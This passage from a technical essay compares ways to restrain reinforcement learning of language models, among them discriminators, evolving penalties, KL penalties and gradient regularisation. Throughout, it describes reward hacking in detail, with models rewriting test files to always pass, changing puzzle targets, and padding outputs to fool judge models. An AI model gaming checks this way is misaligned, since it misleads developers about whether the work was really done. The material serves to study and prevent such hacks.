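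The evidence is a single comparison of response lengths, and GAD has no task reward that could have restrained the model. Chi and colleagues don't identify what the discriminator was responding to. If GPT-5-Chat's answers were longer than the chat model's when they froze the discriminator, both failures could have contributed. The stale ratio would have kept rewarding extra length after the chat model's answers had become as long as GPT-5-Chat's. Once they were longer than any in the discriminator's training data, the reward for length would have come from extrapolation.

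Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of opponent, a language model critic that reads an output and proposes one likely fault, such as a false claim or a test that the program would fail. An external validator then checks the proposal. On programming problems, the share of a frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. The choice of critic had little effect on the programs, which solved 92.1% of problems on the HumanEval benchmark under the frozen critic and 93.3% under the trained one, a difference of about two problems out of 164.

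Their biography task shows how a frozen critic can produce misleading results:

| Training | Correct facts per biography | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Co-trained critic | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

Training with the frozen critic produced the highest share of correct facts, but partly because the model learned to state fewer facts. The validator prevented the critic from rewarding false claims, so the model avoided criticism by making fewer claims for the critic to check.

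Policies trained against fixed AI-text detectors also learn to pass them, as David and Gervais (2025) found in *AuthorMist*.

Neither GAPT nor VARL includes a run with a frozen discriminator, so their results don't show how much of the benefit comes from keeping the discriminator current. The papers do provide two detailed update procedures.

### Warm-up

A new discriminator returns roughly the same score for everything, so its reward is mostly noise. A warm-up gives it time to learn the initial difference between demonstrations and policy samples.

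Damani and colleagues train only VARL's discriminator for the first 20 steps and leave the policy unchanged. In GAPT, both networks train from the start. Wu and colleagues update the discriminator once for every five of the first 200 policy updates, or 40 times.

GAD's warm-up lasts a full epoch, or about 780 steps. During it, the chat model learns to imitate GPT-5-Chat's answers by ordinary fine-tuning, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart. Skipping the fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's test score from 50.8 to 49.7. Chi and colleagues think this is because the discriminator could then tell the answers apart too easily early in training. A developer whose starting policy is far from the demonstrations may therefore need to fine-tune the policy first, rather than give the discriminator a longer warm-up.

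### When to update

After the warm-up, both methods update the discriminator only under certain conditions, to stop it from getting too far ahead of the policy.

| | GAPT (music model) | VARL (language models) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition for an update | The average discriminator reward over the last three policy updates is above 1.0 | The discriminator's accuracy on the latest policy samples is below 80% |
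| Policy samples used | Current samples | Half recent and half historical, all passing the verifier |
| Learning rate of the discriminator | Up to 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate of the policy | Up to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| With an ideal discriminator and a perfect match | No update, because the average reward is 0.69 | An update at every step, because accuracy is 50% |

GAPT's reward is $-\log(1-D)$, which equals 1.0 when $D$ is about 0.63. The average reward can exceed 1.0 even when the average $D$ is below 0.63, because the reward rises faster at high scores. If half the outputs score 0.9 and half score 0.1, the average $D$ is 0.5 but the average reward is 1.2.

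An ideal, up-to-date discriminator cannot give an average reward above $\log 2$, or about 0.69, because the average equals $\log 2$ minus a KL divergence. An average above 1.0 therefore indicates that the discriminator is out of date or wrong. In GAPT's run, using this threshold to trigger discriminator updates led to only 27 of them during the last 800 policy updates.

The two-style example shows a weakness in this rule. With the original scores, the average reward passes 1.0 when the policy writes 41% of its outputs in B. An ideal discriminator would then update, and the rewards would become 0.62 for A and 0.79 for B. The average reward could then never exceed 0.79, so the discriminator would not update again. Because B would still earn more than A, the policy would keep moving towards B until it collapsed onto it.

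GAPT didn't stall like this, since its condition was met 27 times. A real discriminator often gives more extreme scores than an ideal one, and GAPT has other reward terms as well as a bonus for varied output. Still, a high threshold can leave a moderately stale discriminator uncorrected. A developer who uses this rule could also update the discriminator on a schedule, for example every 25 steps, whatever the average reward.

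VARL's rule works better in the same example. At first the discriminator correctly identifies the 90% of policy outputs that are in style A, so it doesn't update. Once B makes up more than 20% of the policy's outputs, accuracy falls below 80% and the updates begin, continuing as the policy approaches an even split. If the policy goes past an even split, the discriminator scores A above B after its next update, which pushes the policy back.

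The accuracy threshold also works with any reward transformation, whereas the threshold of 1.0 is specific to $-\log(1-D)$. If the reward were $D$, the equivalent threshold would be roughly 0.63.

It is unclear whether either condition is necessary. GAD updates its discriminator on every batch, and Chi and colleagues report stable training. Neither Damani and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues compare their rule with a simpler one. Damani and colleagues say engineering effort reduced instability but didn't eliminate it.

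### Replay

A discriminator trained only on the latest samples can stop detecting earlier exploits and can make the policy cycle between habits. In the two-style example, if the developer retrains the discriminator only after the policy has moved entirely to B, the new scores are 1 for A and 0.333 for B. The policy then moves entirely to A, and the next retraining sends it back to B.

VARL uses replay to reduce both problems. It keeps one buffer of the most recent passing samples and a second, called a reservoir, with a roughly uniform random selection of all passing samples so far. Each buffer supplies half of the policy samples in each discriminator batch. In a standard reservoir of 10,000 samples, the 50,000th sample has a 10,000/50,000, or one in five, chance of replacing a random older sample. This gives early and late samples the same chance of being in the reservoir.

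Replay dampens the cycle. Suppose the policy has just moved entirely to B, but the reservoir contains equal numbers of As and Bs. The combined policy samples are 75% B, so an ideal discriminator scores A at 0.67 and B at 0.4. A is still favoured, but by a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3.

The cost is that the discriminator no longer estimates the current density ratio. If $h$ is the distribution of the stored samples, an ideal discriminator gives every output a score of ½ when

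$$\tfrac{1}{2}\pi(y) + \tfrac{1}{2}h(y) = \rho(y)$$

or $\pi = 2\rho - h$. If 90% of the stored samples are in style A, the scores for A and B are equal only when the current policy writes A just 10% of the time. Replay therefore encourages the policy to overcorrect for its past habits until the reservoir catches up.

Overcorrection is useful when the model used to cheat. In VARL's arithmetic puzzle, 10% of the demonstrations cheat by editing the tests. If 19% of the samples stored in the reservoir cheated, an ideal discriminator would score cheating and honest answers equally when 1% of the current passing answers cheated. Damani and colleagues observed a rate close to this, but they don't report what the reservoir contained, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

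Without replay, the same discriminator would become dangerous once the policy stopped cheating, because cheats would then appear in the demonstrations but not among the policy samples, and an ideal discriminator would give them a score of 1. Replay delays this problem, but removing the cheats from the demonstrations eliminates it.

### Signs of trouble in the logs

Three numbers are worth recording at every step: the discriminator's accuracy on the policy's passing outputs, its accuracy on held-out demonstrations, and the average $D$ of the passing outputs. The developer should calculate them on new samples before the discriminator trains on those samples. GAPT's logs instead average accuracy and loss over the eight gradient steps in each discriminator update, so accuracy looks higher and loss lower than if they were measured before the update.

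When the discriminator is **too strong**, its accuracy is close to 100% on both classes and the average $D$ is close to zero. With a gated reward, the policy also learns the task more slowly. Updating the discriminator less often can help, but the developer should first check for an easy giveaway such as formatting. If there is one, slower updates will only postpone the problem.

The discriminator is **too weak** if its accuracy is about 50% and its loss is close to 1.39, even though a reader can easily tell the policy's outputs from the demonstrations. (Software that averages the loss over examples, instead of adding the two classes, will report 0.69.) Another sign is an average $D$ on the policy's outputs that stays well above ½, because an ideal, up-to-date discriminator can't give them more than ½ on average. Replay can push the average slightly above ½ even when nothing is wrong. The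 remedies are to update the discriminator more often, raise its learning rate, or use a feature map that keeps more of the output.

When a discriminator is **forgetful**, its numbers for current samples look normal, but the same habit keeps disappearing from the policy's output and returning. To detect forgetting, the developer can save a few hundred policy samples every 20 steps, keep them out of training, and rescore them regularly with the current discriminator. Suppose programs with edited tests, saved at step 40, score 0.05 at step 60 and 0.7 at step 140. If the demonstrations contain no such programs, the discriminator has forgotten the exploit. A rising score can be correct, though, because old samples in a style that people use should score higher once the policy stops using it.

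Oscillation alone doesn't prove forgetting, since reliance on a cue such as length can also cause it, as in VARL's runs with raw stories.

### Testing with a fresh classifier

A loss near 1.39 can mean either a close match or a discriminator that has stopped learning. Training a new classifier on the current policy's outputs helps to tell which.

The rail company could run the test as follows:

1. Pause training and have the policy write new reports from the technicians' notes, keeping only the reports that pass the automatic check.
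2. Train a new classifier on the 13,200 demonstrations and an equal number of new reports. It should start from the original pretrained weights, not the discriminator's, and use the same feature map.
3. Test it on the 1,000 technicians' reports that the company held out and 1,000 policy reports written from the same notes.
4. Test the co-trained discriminator on the same 2,000 reports.

| Co-trained discriminator | Fresh classifier | Likely meaning |
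|---|---|---|
| About 50% accurate | About 50% accurate | Neither classifier can detect a difference in what it reads |
| About 50% accurate | 85% accurate | The co-trained discriminator is weak or stale |
| 85% accurate | 85% accurate | The discriminator is current, and the policy's reports are still recognisable |
| 85% accurate | About 50% accurate | The fresh classifier needs more data or more training |

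With 2,000 test reports, the standard error of an accuracy near 50% is about 1.1 percentage points. An accuracy of 52% could therefore be chance, but 55% almost certainly isn't.

The results also give a minimum distance between the two distributions. If the held-out loss, summed over the two classes, is $L$, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at least $(\log 4 - L)/2$, apart from sampling error. A loss of 1.10 gives at least 0.14, on a scale from 0 to 0.69. Accuracy is easier to interpret. If the classifier is 80% accurate on balanced classes, at least 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60%, of the policy's outputs would have to change for the two distributions to match.

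These are lower bounds, so a poor result for the fresh classifier doesn't prove that the distributions match. The company can check the test by running it on samples from the starting policy, which should be easy to tell apart from the technicians' reports. It can also repeat the test on the raw reports instead of the feature map's output. If the fresh classifier is 50% accurate on the feature map's output and 90% accurate on the raw reports, the policy's reports still differ from the technicians' in something that the feature map removes. The company can then read the most confidently classified reports to see whether that difference matters.

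### Penalties that change during training

A developer can also keep a restraint current without demonstrations. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, keep the reward model fixed and add written penalties to it during training. Their method, Dynalize, repeats the following cycle:

1. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent outputs with their reward scores. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to favour.
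2. It proposes at most one new penalty, such as one for replies that begin with "Okay", and only if it finds the habit in the outputs for at least two prompts. A further check discards proposals that duplicate an active penalty.
3. A smaller language model checks every training output against all active penalties, and each one that applies subtracts 0.5 from the reward.
4. When none of the sampled outputs in a step triggers a penalty, the system removes it.

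Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on two tasks, writing counselling replies and writing short stories. An external benchmark measured the quality of each.

| Training | Counselling, best | Counselling, late average | Stories, best | Stories, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

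With the reward model alone, the reward kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues measured. By the end, about 60% of counselling replies began with "Okay" and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The penalties improved both the best and the late results, although the policy scored lower on the reward model. The language model that proposed the penalties also judged the main counselling results, which could have favoured Dynalize. With a different judge, Kimi-K3, the gap in late results was almost the same size, 4.05 against 3.59.

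They also tried to repair the reward model by retraining it on the original 30,000 comparisons plus about 15,000 that targeted the known exploits. A policy trained on the new version exploited it too, mostly in new ways. The repair may have been weak, since the model's accuracy on held-out comparisons rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. Still, the result suggests that retraining a discriminator once and freezing it again wouldn't be enough.

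Developers can inspect written penalties and delete bad ones. The penalties can also catch habits that also appear in the demonstrations. But they cover only habits that a language model can notice and describe, and only after the policy has started using them. Checking every output also takes extra compute.

A penalty also doesn't account for how often people show the same habit. If people begin 5% of their replies with "Okay", a current discriminator stops discouraging it when the policy also does so in 5% of its replies, but a penalty still subtracts 0.5 from each such reply. Removing a penalty once the habit disappears resembles training a discriminator without replay, since the habit can return and spread until the system proposes the penalty again. Keeping a list of removed penalties and checking a few outputs against them at each step would guard against this and take little compute.

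## Measuring the effect on reward hacking

The training reward can't reveal reward hacking, because it rises whether the policy learns the task or learns to cheat. A developer also needs a trusted reward that isn't used in training, and the training reward is then called the proxy reward. An output that passes the proxy reward but fails the trusted one is a hack. The gap between the average proxy reward and the average trusted reward estimates how common hacks are.

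For most tasks, a trusted reward is expensive or doesn't exist. Gao and colleagues, for example, had to use a large reward model in place of human ratings.

### Countdown-Code

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task whose trusted reward is exact and takes little compute to calculate. The task is the arithmetic puzzle that VARL used, in which the model must combine a few given numbers into an expression that equals a target, using each number exactly once. With the numbers 2, 29 and 54 and the target 56, one solution is 54/2 + 29.

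The puzzle comes as two Python files. The file solution.py contains the numbers, the target and an empty slot for the expression, and test.py contains the function that checks the expression. The model returns both files. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned test accepts the returned solution, and the trusted reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem.

A model can therefore cheat by editing the test so that it always returns True, or by changing the target in solution.py to a number it can reach. Khalifa and colleagues observed both. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained by reinforcement learning alone, hacked in about 60% of its answers, always by changing the target. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which they had first fine-tuned on answers from o4-mini, hacked in 96%, always by editing the test.

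The fine-tuning data contained 15,599 answers, about 1.2% of which were hacks. Without the fine-tuning, six of the eight models didn't learn to hack. With it, the hacking rates of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90% during reinforcement learning, though Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. In tests with fine-tuning sets of 2,000 answers, Qwen2.5-3B reached a hacking rate of about 19% when 5% of the answers were hacks, and roughly 50% when 10% or 20% were. The researchers had filtered the data with the proxy reward, which can't remove hacks because hacks pass it.

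### VARL on the puzzle

Damani and colleagues used 15,000 demonstrations by o4-mini, 10% of them hacks, which made the data far more conducive to cheating than the original set. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on these demonstrations and started every other method from the fine-tuned model. They ran reinforcement learning for one pass through the data, about 117 steps of 128 prompts each, and tested the models on 800 puzzles.

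| Training | Reward | True accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | None | About 20% | Little |
| Verifier only | Proxy | Below 4% | Above 96% |
| Discriminator only | $D$ | Little improvement | Little |
| VARL | Proxy × $D$ | About 60% | 1% |
| Oracle | Trusted reward | Slightly above VARL | No incentive |

The model trained on the verifier alone stopped doing arithmetic and rewrote the test. Training on the discriminator alone kept the model from cheating but didn't teach it to solve puzzles, presumably because a wrong expression looks much like a right one. VARL performed almost as well as the oracle, which was trained on a reward that developers normally don't have.

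The hacking rate of VARL's policy rose around step 30, then fell back to near zero. If the step count includes the discriminator's 20-step warm-up, the rise came about ten policy updates into training. Damani and colleagues hypothesise that the discriminator learned to recognise hacks once they became common, which fits the timing.

The policy's growing skill may also have helped. A hack passes five times as often as an honest answer when 20% of honest answers pass, but less than twice as often when 60% do. In the earlier calculation for a gated reward, with 10% of demonstrations cheating, this change alone lowers the balance point from 24% of answers to 14%. The experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

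The measured hacking rate of 1% could be too low. It is the average proxy reward minus the average trusted reward, and the model has to copy the entire test file into its answer. If a copying error makes a correct expression fail, the answer gets a proxy reward of 0 and a trusted reward of 1, which cancels one hack. A policy with hacks in 3% of its answers and such copying errors in 2% would have a measured rate of 1%. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this by counting the answers that pass the proxy and fail the trusted reward.

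The trusted reward may also miss changed targets. Damani and colleagues compute it by running the returned solution.py against the original test.py. If the test takes its target from the returned file, an answer with a changed target passes both rewards and counts as a true success. They used Qwen2.5-3B, the model that learned to change the target in the original study. Fine-tuning on o4-mini's answers probably steered it towards editing the test instead, and the VARL answer printed in the paper keeps the original target. Anyone repeating the experiment should still compare the returned numbers and target with those in the prompt.

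The experiment also measured hacking only on the puzzle. In the original study, hacking spread to HumanEval's programming problems, so a full test of VARL would measure it there too. The abstract in the ICML 2026 listing of Damani and colleagues' work covers bug fixing and stories but not the puzzle, so the puzzle result may have had less outside scrutiny.

### Unwanted rewrites in bug fixing

The prompt in VARL's bug-fixing task asks the model to correct the code without rewriting everything, but the tests can't check whether it complies. A policy that ignores this instruction still gets the full reward, so rewriting a program from scratch is a hack in the broad sense, even though it doesn't cheat the tests and the new program may work.

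The measure withheld from training here is edit distance, the number of tokens that must be deleted or inserted to turn the buggy program into the fix. For example, replacing a caret with a double asterisk counts as two edits. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on 500 bugs from programming problems that weren't in the training set.

VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as high as training on the verifier alone, and its edits were close in size to the human ones. The verifier-only policy made extremely large edits. In one example, it discarded the buggy program's method, wrote a new function that added up the differences between neighbouring numbers, and got the answer wrong. Fine-tuning on human fixes and training on the discriminator alone both produced small edits but struggled to improve accuracy. The model can see how small the edits are in the human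 fixes, but it can't tell from the text alone what makes a fix correct.

The comparison omits a simpler baseline, which is to subtract a small amount from the reward for each edited token. This penalty would always favour the smallest edit that passes, while an up-to-date discriminator stops favouring small edits once the model makes them as often as humans do. The experiment doesn't show whether this difference matters in practice. Edit distance is easy to compute, and it is useful here mainly because it lets the researchers check the result. The case for a discriminator is stronger for qualities that nobody can compute, such as readability.

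The researchers also didn't keep a trusted measure of correctness out of training. In both training and evaluation, a fix is correct if it passes all the tests, so a wrong fix that fails only on an edge case the tests miss counts as correct in both. Khalifa and colleagues dealt with this on HumanEval by showing the model up to three tests per problem and hiding the rest, and the same split would work for bug fixing.

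### VARL against the KL penalty

Damani and colleagues also tested whether a KL penalty could replace the discriminator. They trained on the task reward with a penalty for diverging from the fine-tuned model, using coefficients $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. VARL used 0.001 in this comparison. On the puzzle, the hacking rate stayed above 96% at all three coefficients, compared with 1% for VARL.

On stories, a stronger KL penalty did keep the outputs closer to human writing, but it limited how often a judge model preferred them to human stories. Removing the penalty raised that rate but made the stories less like human ones. VARL raised the rate from 2% to 22%, similar to the KL-regularised policies, and its stories were closer to human ones than those produced under even the strongest penalty.

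The puzzle result looks damning, but the size of the penalty explains much of it. Suppose the fine-tuned model hacks in 1% of its answers. Raising that to 96%, with everything else in proportion, gives a KL divergence of

$$0.96 \log\frac{0.96}{0.01} + 0.04 \log\frac{0.04}{0.99} \approx 4.25$$

If the fine-tuned model hacks in 1% of its answers, learning to hack more raises the policy's proxy reward from about 0.2 to nearly 1, while the KL penalty at $\beta = 0.01$ lowers its reward by about 0.04. Even if the fine-tuned model hacked only once in a million answers, the penalty would be 0.13. To cancel the gain in the 1% case, $\beta$ would have to be nearly 0.2, about twenty times the strongest setting tested. By contrast, a discriminator that gives hacks a $D$ of 0.02 removes 98% of their reward.

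The KL-regularised policies also did worse than their own objective would suggest. He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *GARDO*, a study of image generators, start from the known formula for the best policy under a KL penalty:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Two outputs with the same reward therefore keep the relative frequency they had in the reference model. On the puzzle, a correct answer and a hack both earn 1, so both become more frequent by the same factor, while failures become less frequent. This makes the optimal policy at least as accurate as the reference model. The reference accuracy is about 20%, so hacks could make up at most about 80% of the optimal policy's answers. They made up more than 96% of the trained policies' answers, so those policies were well short of the optimum.

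A likely reason is that the same edit to the test works on every puzzle, while solving each puzzle honestly requires its own expression. Updates from different prompts therefore all reinforce the same hack. Once all eight samples for a prompt are hacks, their advantages are zero and only the weak KL term pulls the policy back. The run lasted 117 steps, which gave the KL term little time to have an effect.

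### Tokens and whole outputs

Damani and colleagues offer a different explanation. They argue that KL constrains individual tokens, whereas style and honesty are properties of a whole output. A hacked answer can reuse most of the tokens and patterns of an honest one, so its KL can stay low.

Taken literally, the distinction doesn't hold. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts is exactly a sum of token terms:

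$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi} \sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

Here $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. Penalising each token is equivalent to penalising the whole output, provided the software sums the token terms rather than averaging them.

The argument still has some merit, because KL measures how improbable a change is, regardless of how much it matters. Suppose the reference model has a 1% chance of starting to edit the test, and the policy now always does so but otherwise writes exactly as the reference model would. The total KL is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. A harmless change in phrasing that adds 0.05 per token over 500 tokens has a total KL of 25. A penalty strong enough to stop the hack would therefore penalise the change in phrasing even more. VARL's discriminator receives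 only the two returned files, so the phrasing of the reasoning can't affect its score, and it can learn to rely on the edited line.

The KL penalty and the discriminator also differ in ways unrelated to tokens. The KL penalty pulls the policy towards a fine-tuned model that solves a fifth of the puzzles, while the discriminator pulls it towards o4-mini's answers, 90% of which don't cheat. The reference model stays fixed, but the discriminator keeps learning from new samples. KL is also subtracted from the reward, whereas $D$ multiplies it. This matters on the puzzle, where the policy could still gain reward by cheating when $D$ was added to the task reward.

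Any of these could account for part of the gap between 96% and 1%. Training the discriminator with samples from the fine-tuned model as its positive class would help narrow this down, because both restraints would then have the same target. If hacking stayed near 1%, o4-mini's better answers couldn't explain the gap. A KL run at a $\beta$ of 0.1 or 0.2 would be even easier to add.

### When KL fails in theory

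A KL penalty can also fail when its coefficient is large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, treat the proxy reward as an output's true value plus a heavy-tailed error. Heavy-tailed means that the probability of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential. With such errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence close to zero, yet their outputs are no better than the reference model's.

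Such a policy behaves almost exactly like the reference model but very occasionally produces an output with an enormous error. Suppose the reference model's reward exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^2$, and the policy raises this probability to $10/t$. That adds about 10 to the average reward, since outputs worth at least $t$ now turn up $10/t$ of the time. The KL divergence is roughly

$$\frac{10}{t} \log(10t)$$

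which is 0.09 when $t$ is 1,000 and 0.0002 when $t$ is a million. The rarer and more extreme the outputs, the less the policy pays for them. With a light tail, such as a probability of $e^{-t}$, the same gain costs a KL of about 10 however large $t$ is.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found mostly light ones. They also searched for texts that would fool one of the models. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of more than 13. They warn that future rewards could have heavier tails. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no upper limit, then relaxing the KL penalty can raise the true value without limit. They concede that real errors probably aren't independent of the true value.

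The theorem doesn't explain the puzzle result, because the pass-or-fail reward there never exceeds 1, and bounded rewards can't fail in this way. But it is relevant to how a discriminator's score is turned into a reward. With an ideal discriminator, the density ratio averages at most 1 over the policy's outputs, so it exceeds $e^s$ with a probability of at most $e^{-s}$. The log-odds and softplus rewards are therefore unbounded but have light upper tails. The square-root reward exceeds $s$ with a probability that can fall almost as slowly as $1/s^2$, which is close to the heavy tail in the example. Of the four transformations that Damani and colleagues compare, only the square root might produce this kind of failure despite a KL penalty.

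Kwa and colleagues also cite Laidlaw and colleagues, who showed that a KL penalty on a policy's actions can be ineffective. They propose instead regularising the occupancy measure, which describes how often the policy reaches each state of its environment. This makes little difference for a model that only writes text, because the state is the text so far and the KL summed over token choices already equals the KL between distributions of finished texts. It could matter more for an agent that operates a computer, where a single command can delete a database. But the heavy-tail problem remains, because Kwa and colleagues' result also covers KL applied to occupancy measures.

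### Restraints that don't need demonstrations

Several recent studies test other ways to prevent reward hacking. They use different models, tasks and flaws, so their hacking rates can't be ranked against VARL's or each other. But the studies show how much a KL penalty's success depends on the set-up.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with a faulty grader. The grader accepted any answer that defined its own run_tests function if the function ran without error, so an empty function earned full marks. Their remedy, persona-preserving regularisation (PPR), is based on the idea that a model has a default character that influences its behaviour under every system prompt (the standing instruction that precedes a user's message). They trained the model under a system prompt called Programmer and applied a KL penalty only to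 what it wrote without that prompt. The table gives results under the Programmer prompt.

| Training | Accuracy | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% ± 6.3 | 49.8% ± 7.8 |
| GRPO with an ordinary KL penalty | 40.7% ± 1.8 | 0% |
| GRPO with PPR | 44.2% ± 3.8 | 0.2% ± 0.4 |

An ordinary KL penalty stopped the hacking completely here. Its coefficient was 0.05, five times the largest that Damani and colleagues tried, and the reference model hadn't been fine-tuned on hacks. This supports the idea that the penalties in the VARL comparison were too weak, but the tasks differ too much to prove it.

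The ordinary penalty also removed most of the gain in accuracy. PPR kept more of it, though the 3.5-point difference is within the spread of the results. PPR was also ahead by 3 to 5 points under the other three system prompts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that preserving the default character makes hacks rarer in every context, so reinforcement learning has fewer to reward.

Gradient regularisation steers training towards flatter regions of the reward rather than keeping the policy near a reference model. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that exploits are often found at sharp peaks, where a small change to the policy would lose the reward. They therefore subtract a multiple of $\|\nabla J\|^2$, the squared length of the policy gradient, from the expected reward. To estimate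 the effect of this term, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute the gradient again on the same samples. In one of their set-ups, this raised the time for an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a negligible increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the samples.

The experiments tested the method on GSM8K maths problems with two kinds of proxy reward. One was an exact check of the answer plus a reward for correct formatting. The other was a score from 1 to 5 from a small judge model that was given the right answer. The table shows true accuracy on test problems.

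| Training | 0.5-billion-parameter policy, exact check | 0.5-billion-parameter policy, judge | 1.5-billion-parameter policy, judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No restraint | 52.1% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

Without a restraint, training against the judge almost destroyed the larger policy's accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues saw such training produce answers full of brackets and invented HTML tags, which misled the judge. The KL penalty prevented most of the damage to the larger policy but helped the smaller one only slightly. When training used the exact check instead, which is hard to exploit, the penalty lowered the smaller policy's accuracy. Each result for the larger policy comes from a single run.

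Their theory assumes continuous actions, unlike a language model's tokens, and they warn that the method may favour exploits that are flat. Countdown-Code could have such an exploit. Once the policy edits the test on every puzzle, all rewards are 1, so all advantages are zero and the gradient vanishes, which makes the exploit a completely flat maximum. They report no experiment of this kind. In their judge experiments, the gradient grew as hacking began, so its length may be worth recording during training, but a drop in its length doesn't prove that the policy isn't hacking.

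*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Liang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) points to a further problem with KL penalties, in this case for image generators. A KL penalty slowed the rise in reward, but when runs with and without it reached similar rewards, their images had similar faults. This matches Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty acted like early stopping in language models. When the reward only checked whether the requested objects were present, the generator tended to leave out the background. Adding a second reward, from a model of human preferences, brought back richer scenes and delayed the hacking, but Liang and colleagues still recommend early stopping because the shortcuts could return in long runs.

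He and colleagues apply the penalty only where they distrust the reward. They rank each image within its batch by the training reward and by two other reward models. If the training reward ranks an image much higher than the other two do, they treat its score as suspect. Penalising only the most suspect 10% or so was enough to prevent hacking in their experiments and left the policy free to change elsewhere. A language-model developer could try the same approach with several judges, but it would fail if all the judges had the same weakness.

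Demonstrations can also restrain a policy without a discriminator. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the reward for an output $y$ with

$$-\big(r(x, y) - r(x, y_{\text{demo}})\big)^2$$

where $y_{\text{demo}}$ is the demonstration for the same prompt. The policy then tries to score as well as the demonstration and loses reward if it scores higher. If a human film review gets 0.7 from a sentiment classifier, a generated review with 0.7 earns 0, while one stuffed with praise that scores 0.99 earns −0.08. In their film-review task, maximising the classifier's score directly gave near-perfect rewards and unnatural text. A KL penalty could fix this, but small changes in its coefficient altered the model's behaviour drastically, which made it costly to tune.

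This method suits graded rewards where people rarely get the maximum score. It wouldn't help on Countdown-Code, where the demonstrations earn the full proxy reward of 1 and a hack would earn the same reward. It also discourages the policy from scoring better than the demonstrations, even when it deserves the higher score.

### Hacks that keep their reward

Damani and colleagues say that VARL won't always prevent reward hacking. A hack keeps its reward if it is common in the demonstrations or if the discriminator can't recognise it.

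A discriminator that reads only the returned files can miss a hack that changes the puzzle's target. Suppose the prompt asks for 56, and the policy returns a file with the numbers 2, 29 and 54, the target 85 and the expression 2 + 29 + 54. The file is a correct solution to a different puzzle, and nothing in it shows that the prompt asked for 56. The discriminator might still detect the hack if the policy always changed the target to the sum of the numbers, because sums would become unusually common. If the policy varied its targets as much as real puzzles do, the discriminator would need to see the prompt.

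Other hacks look exactly like good human work. In bug fixing, changing "less than" to "less than or equal to" is a typical human repair. If the changed program passes an incomplete set of tests but fails on an untested input, it gets the full task reward and probably a high $D$. Training could make such fixes more common, since they score well on both parts of the reward. Catching the mistake would take more thorough tests rather than more demonstrations.

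The discriminator also reduces the reward for good solutions that people rarely write. In the earlier bug-fixing illustration, it scored small edits at 0.82 and rewrites at 0.11. Suppose a program uses a method that is too slow, so a rewrite always passes while a small edit passes only one time in five. The rewrite earns 0.11 on average and the small edit earns 0.2 × 0.82, or about 0.16, so training would favour the small edit. A discriminator that is given the buggy program could learn that people rewrite slow programs, but only if the demonstrations contain enough examples. A developer can look for this problem by reading the outputs that pass the verifier but get the lowest $D$, and deciding which of them deserved a higher score.

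## Measuring the effect on diversity

Mode collapse is visible only across many outputs, and according to the essay *Generative AI mode collapse*, this is partly why it persists. Each answer looks polished by itself, so casual users don't notice how similar the answers are.

### How a score for one output can discourage repetition

The discriminators in VARL and GAPT score each output separately, but the scores still reflect how common each kind of output is, as with the storm openings in the lighthouse stories.

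VARL's story experiment provides an example. Damani and colleagues found an ominous tone in just over half of the stories from a policy trained on a judge model's verdicts alone, and in about 10% of human stories. Taking the policy's share as 50%, an ideal discriminator that read only the tone would return

$$D^*(\text{ominous}) = \frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.50} \approx 0.167, \qquad D^*(\text{other}) = \frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.50} \approx 0.643$$

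An ominous story would then score about a quarter as much as an equally successful story in another tone. These scores are calculated rather than measured, because that policy was trained without a discriminator.

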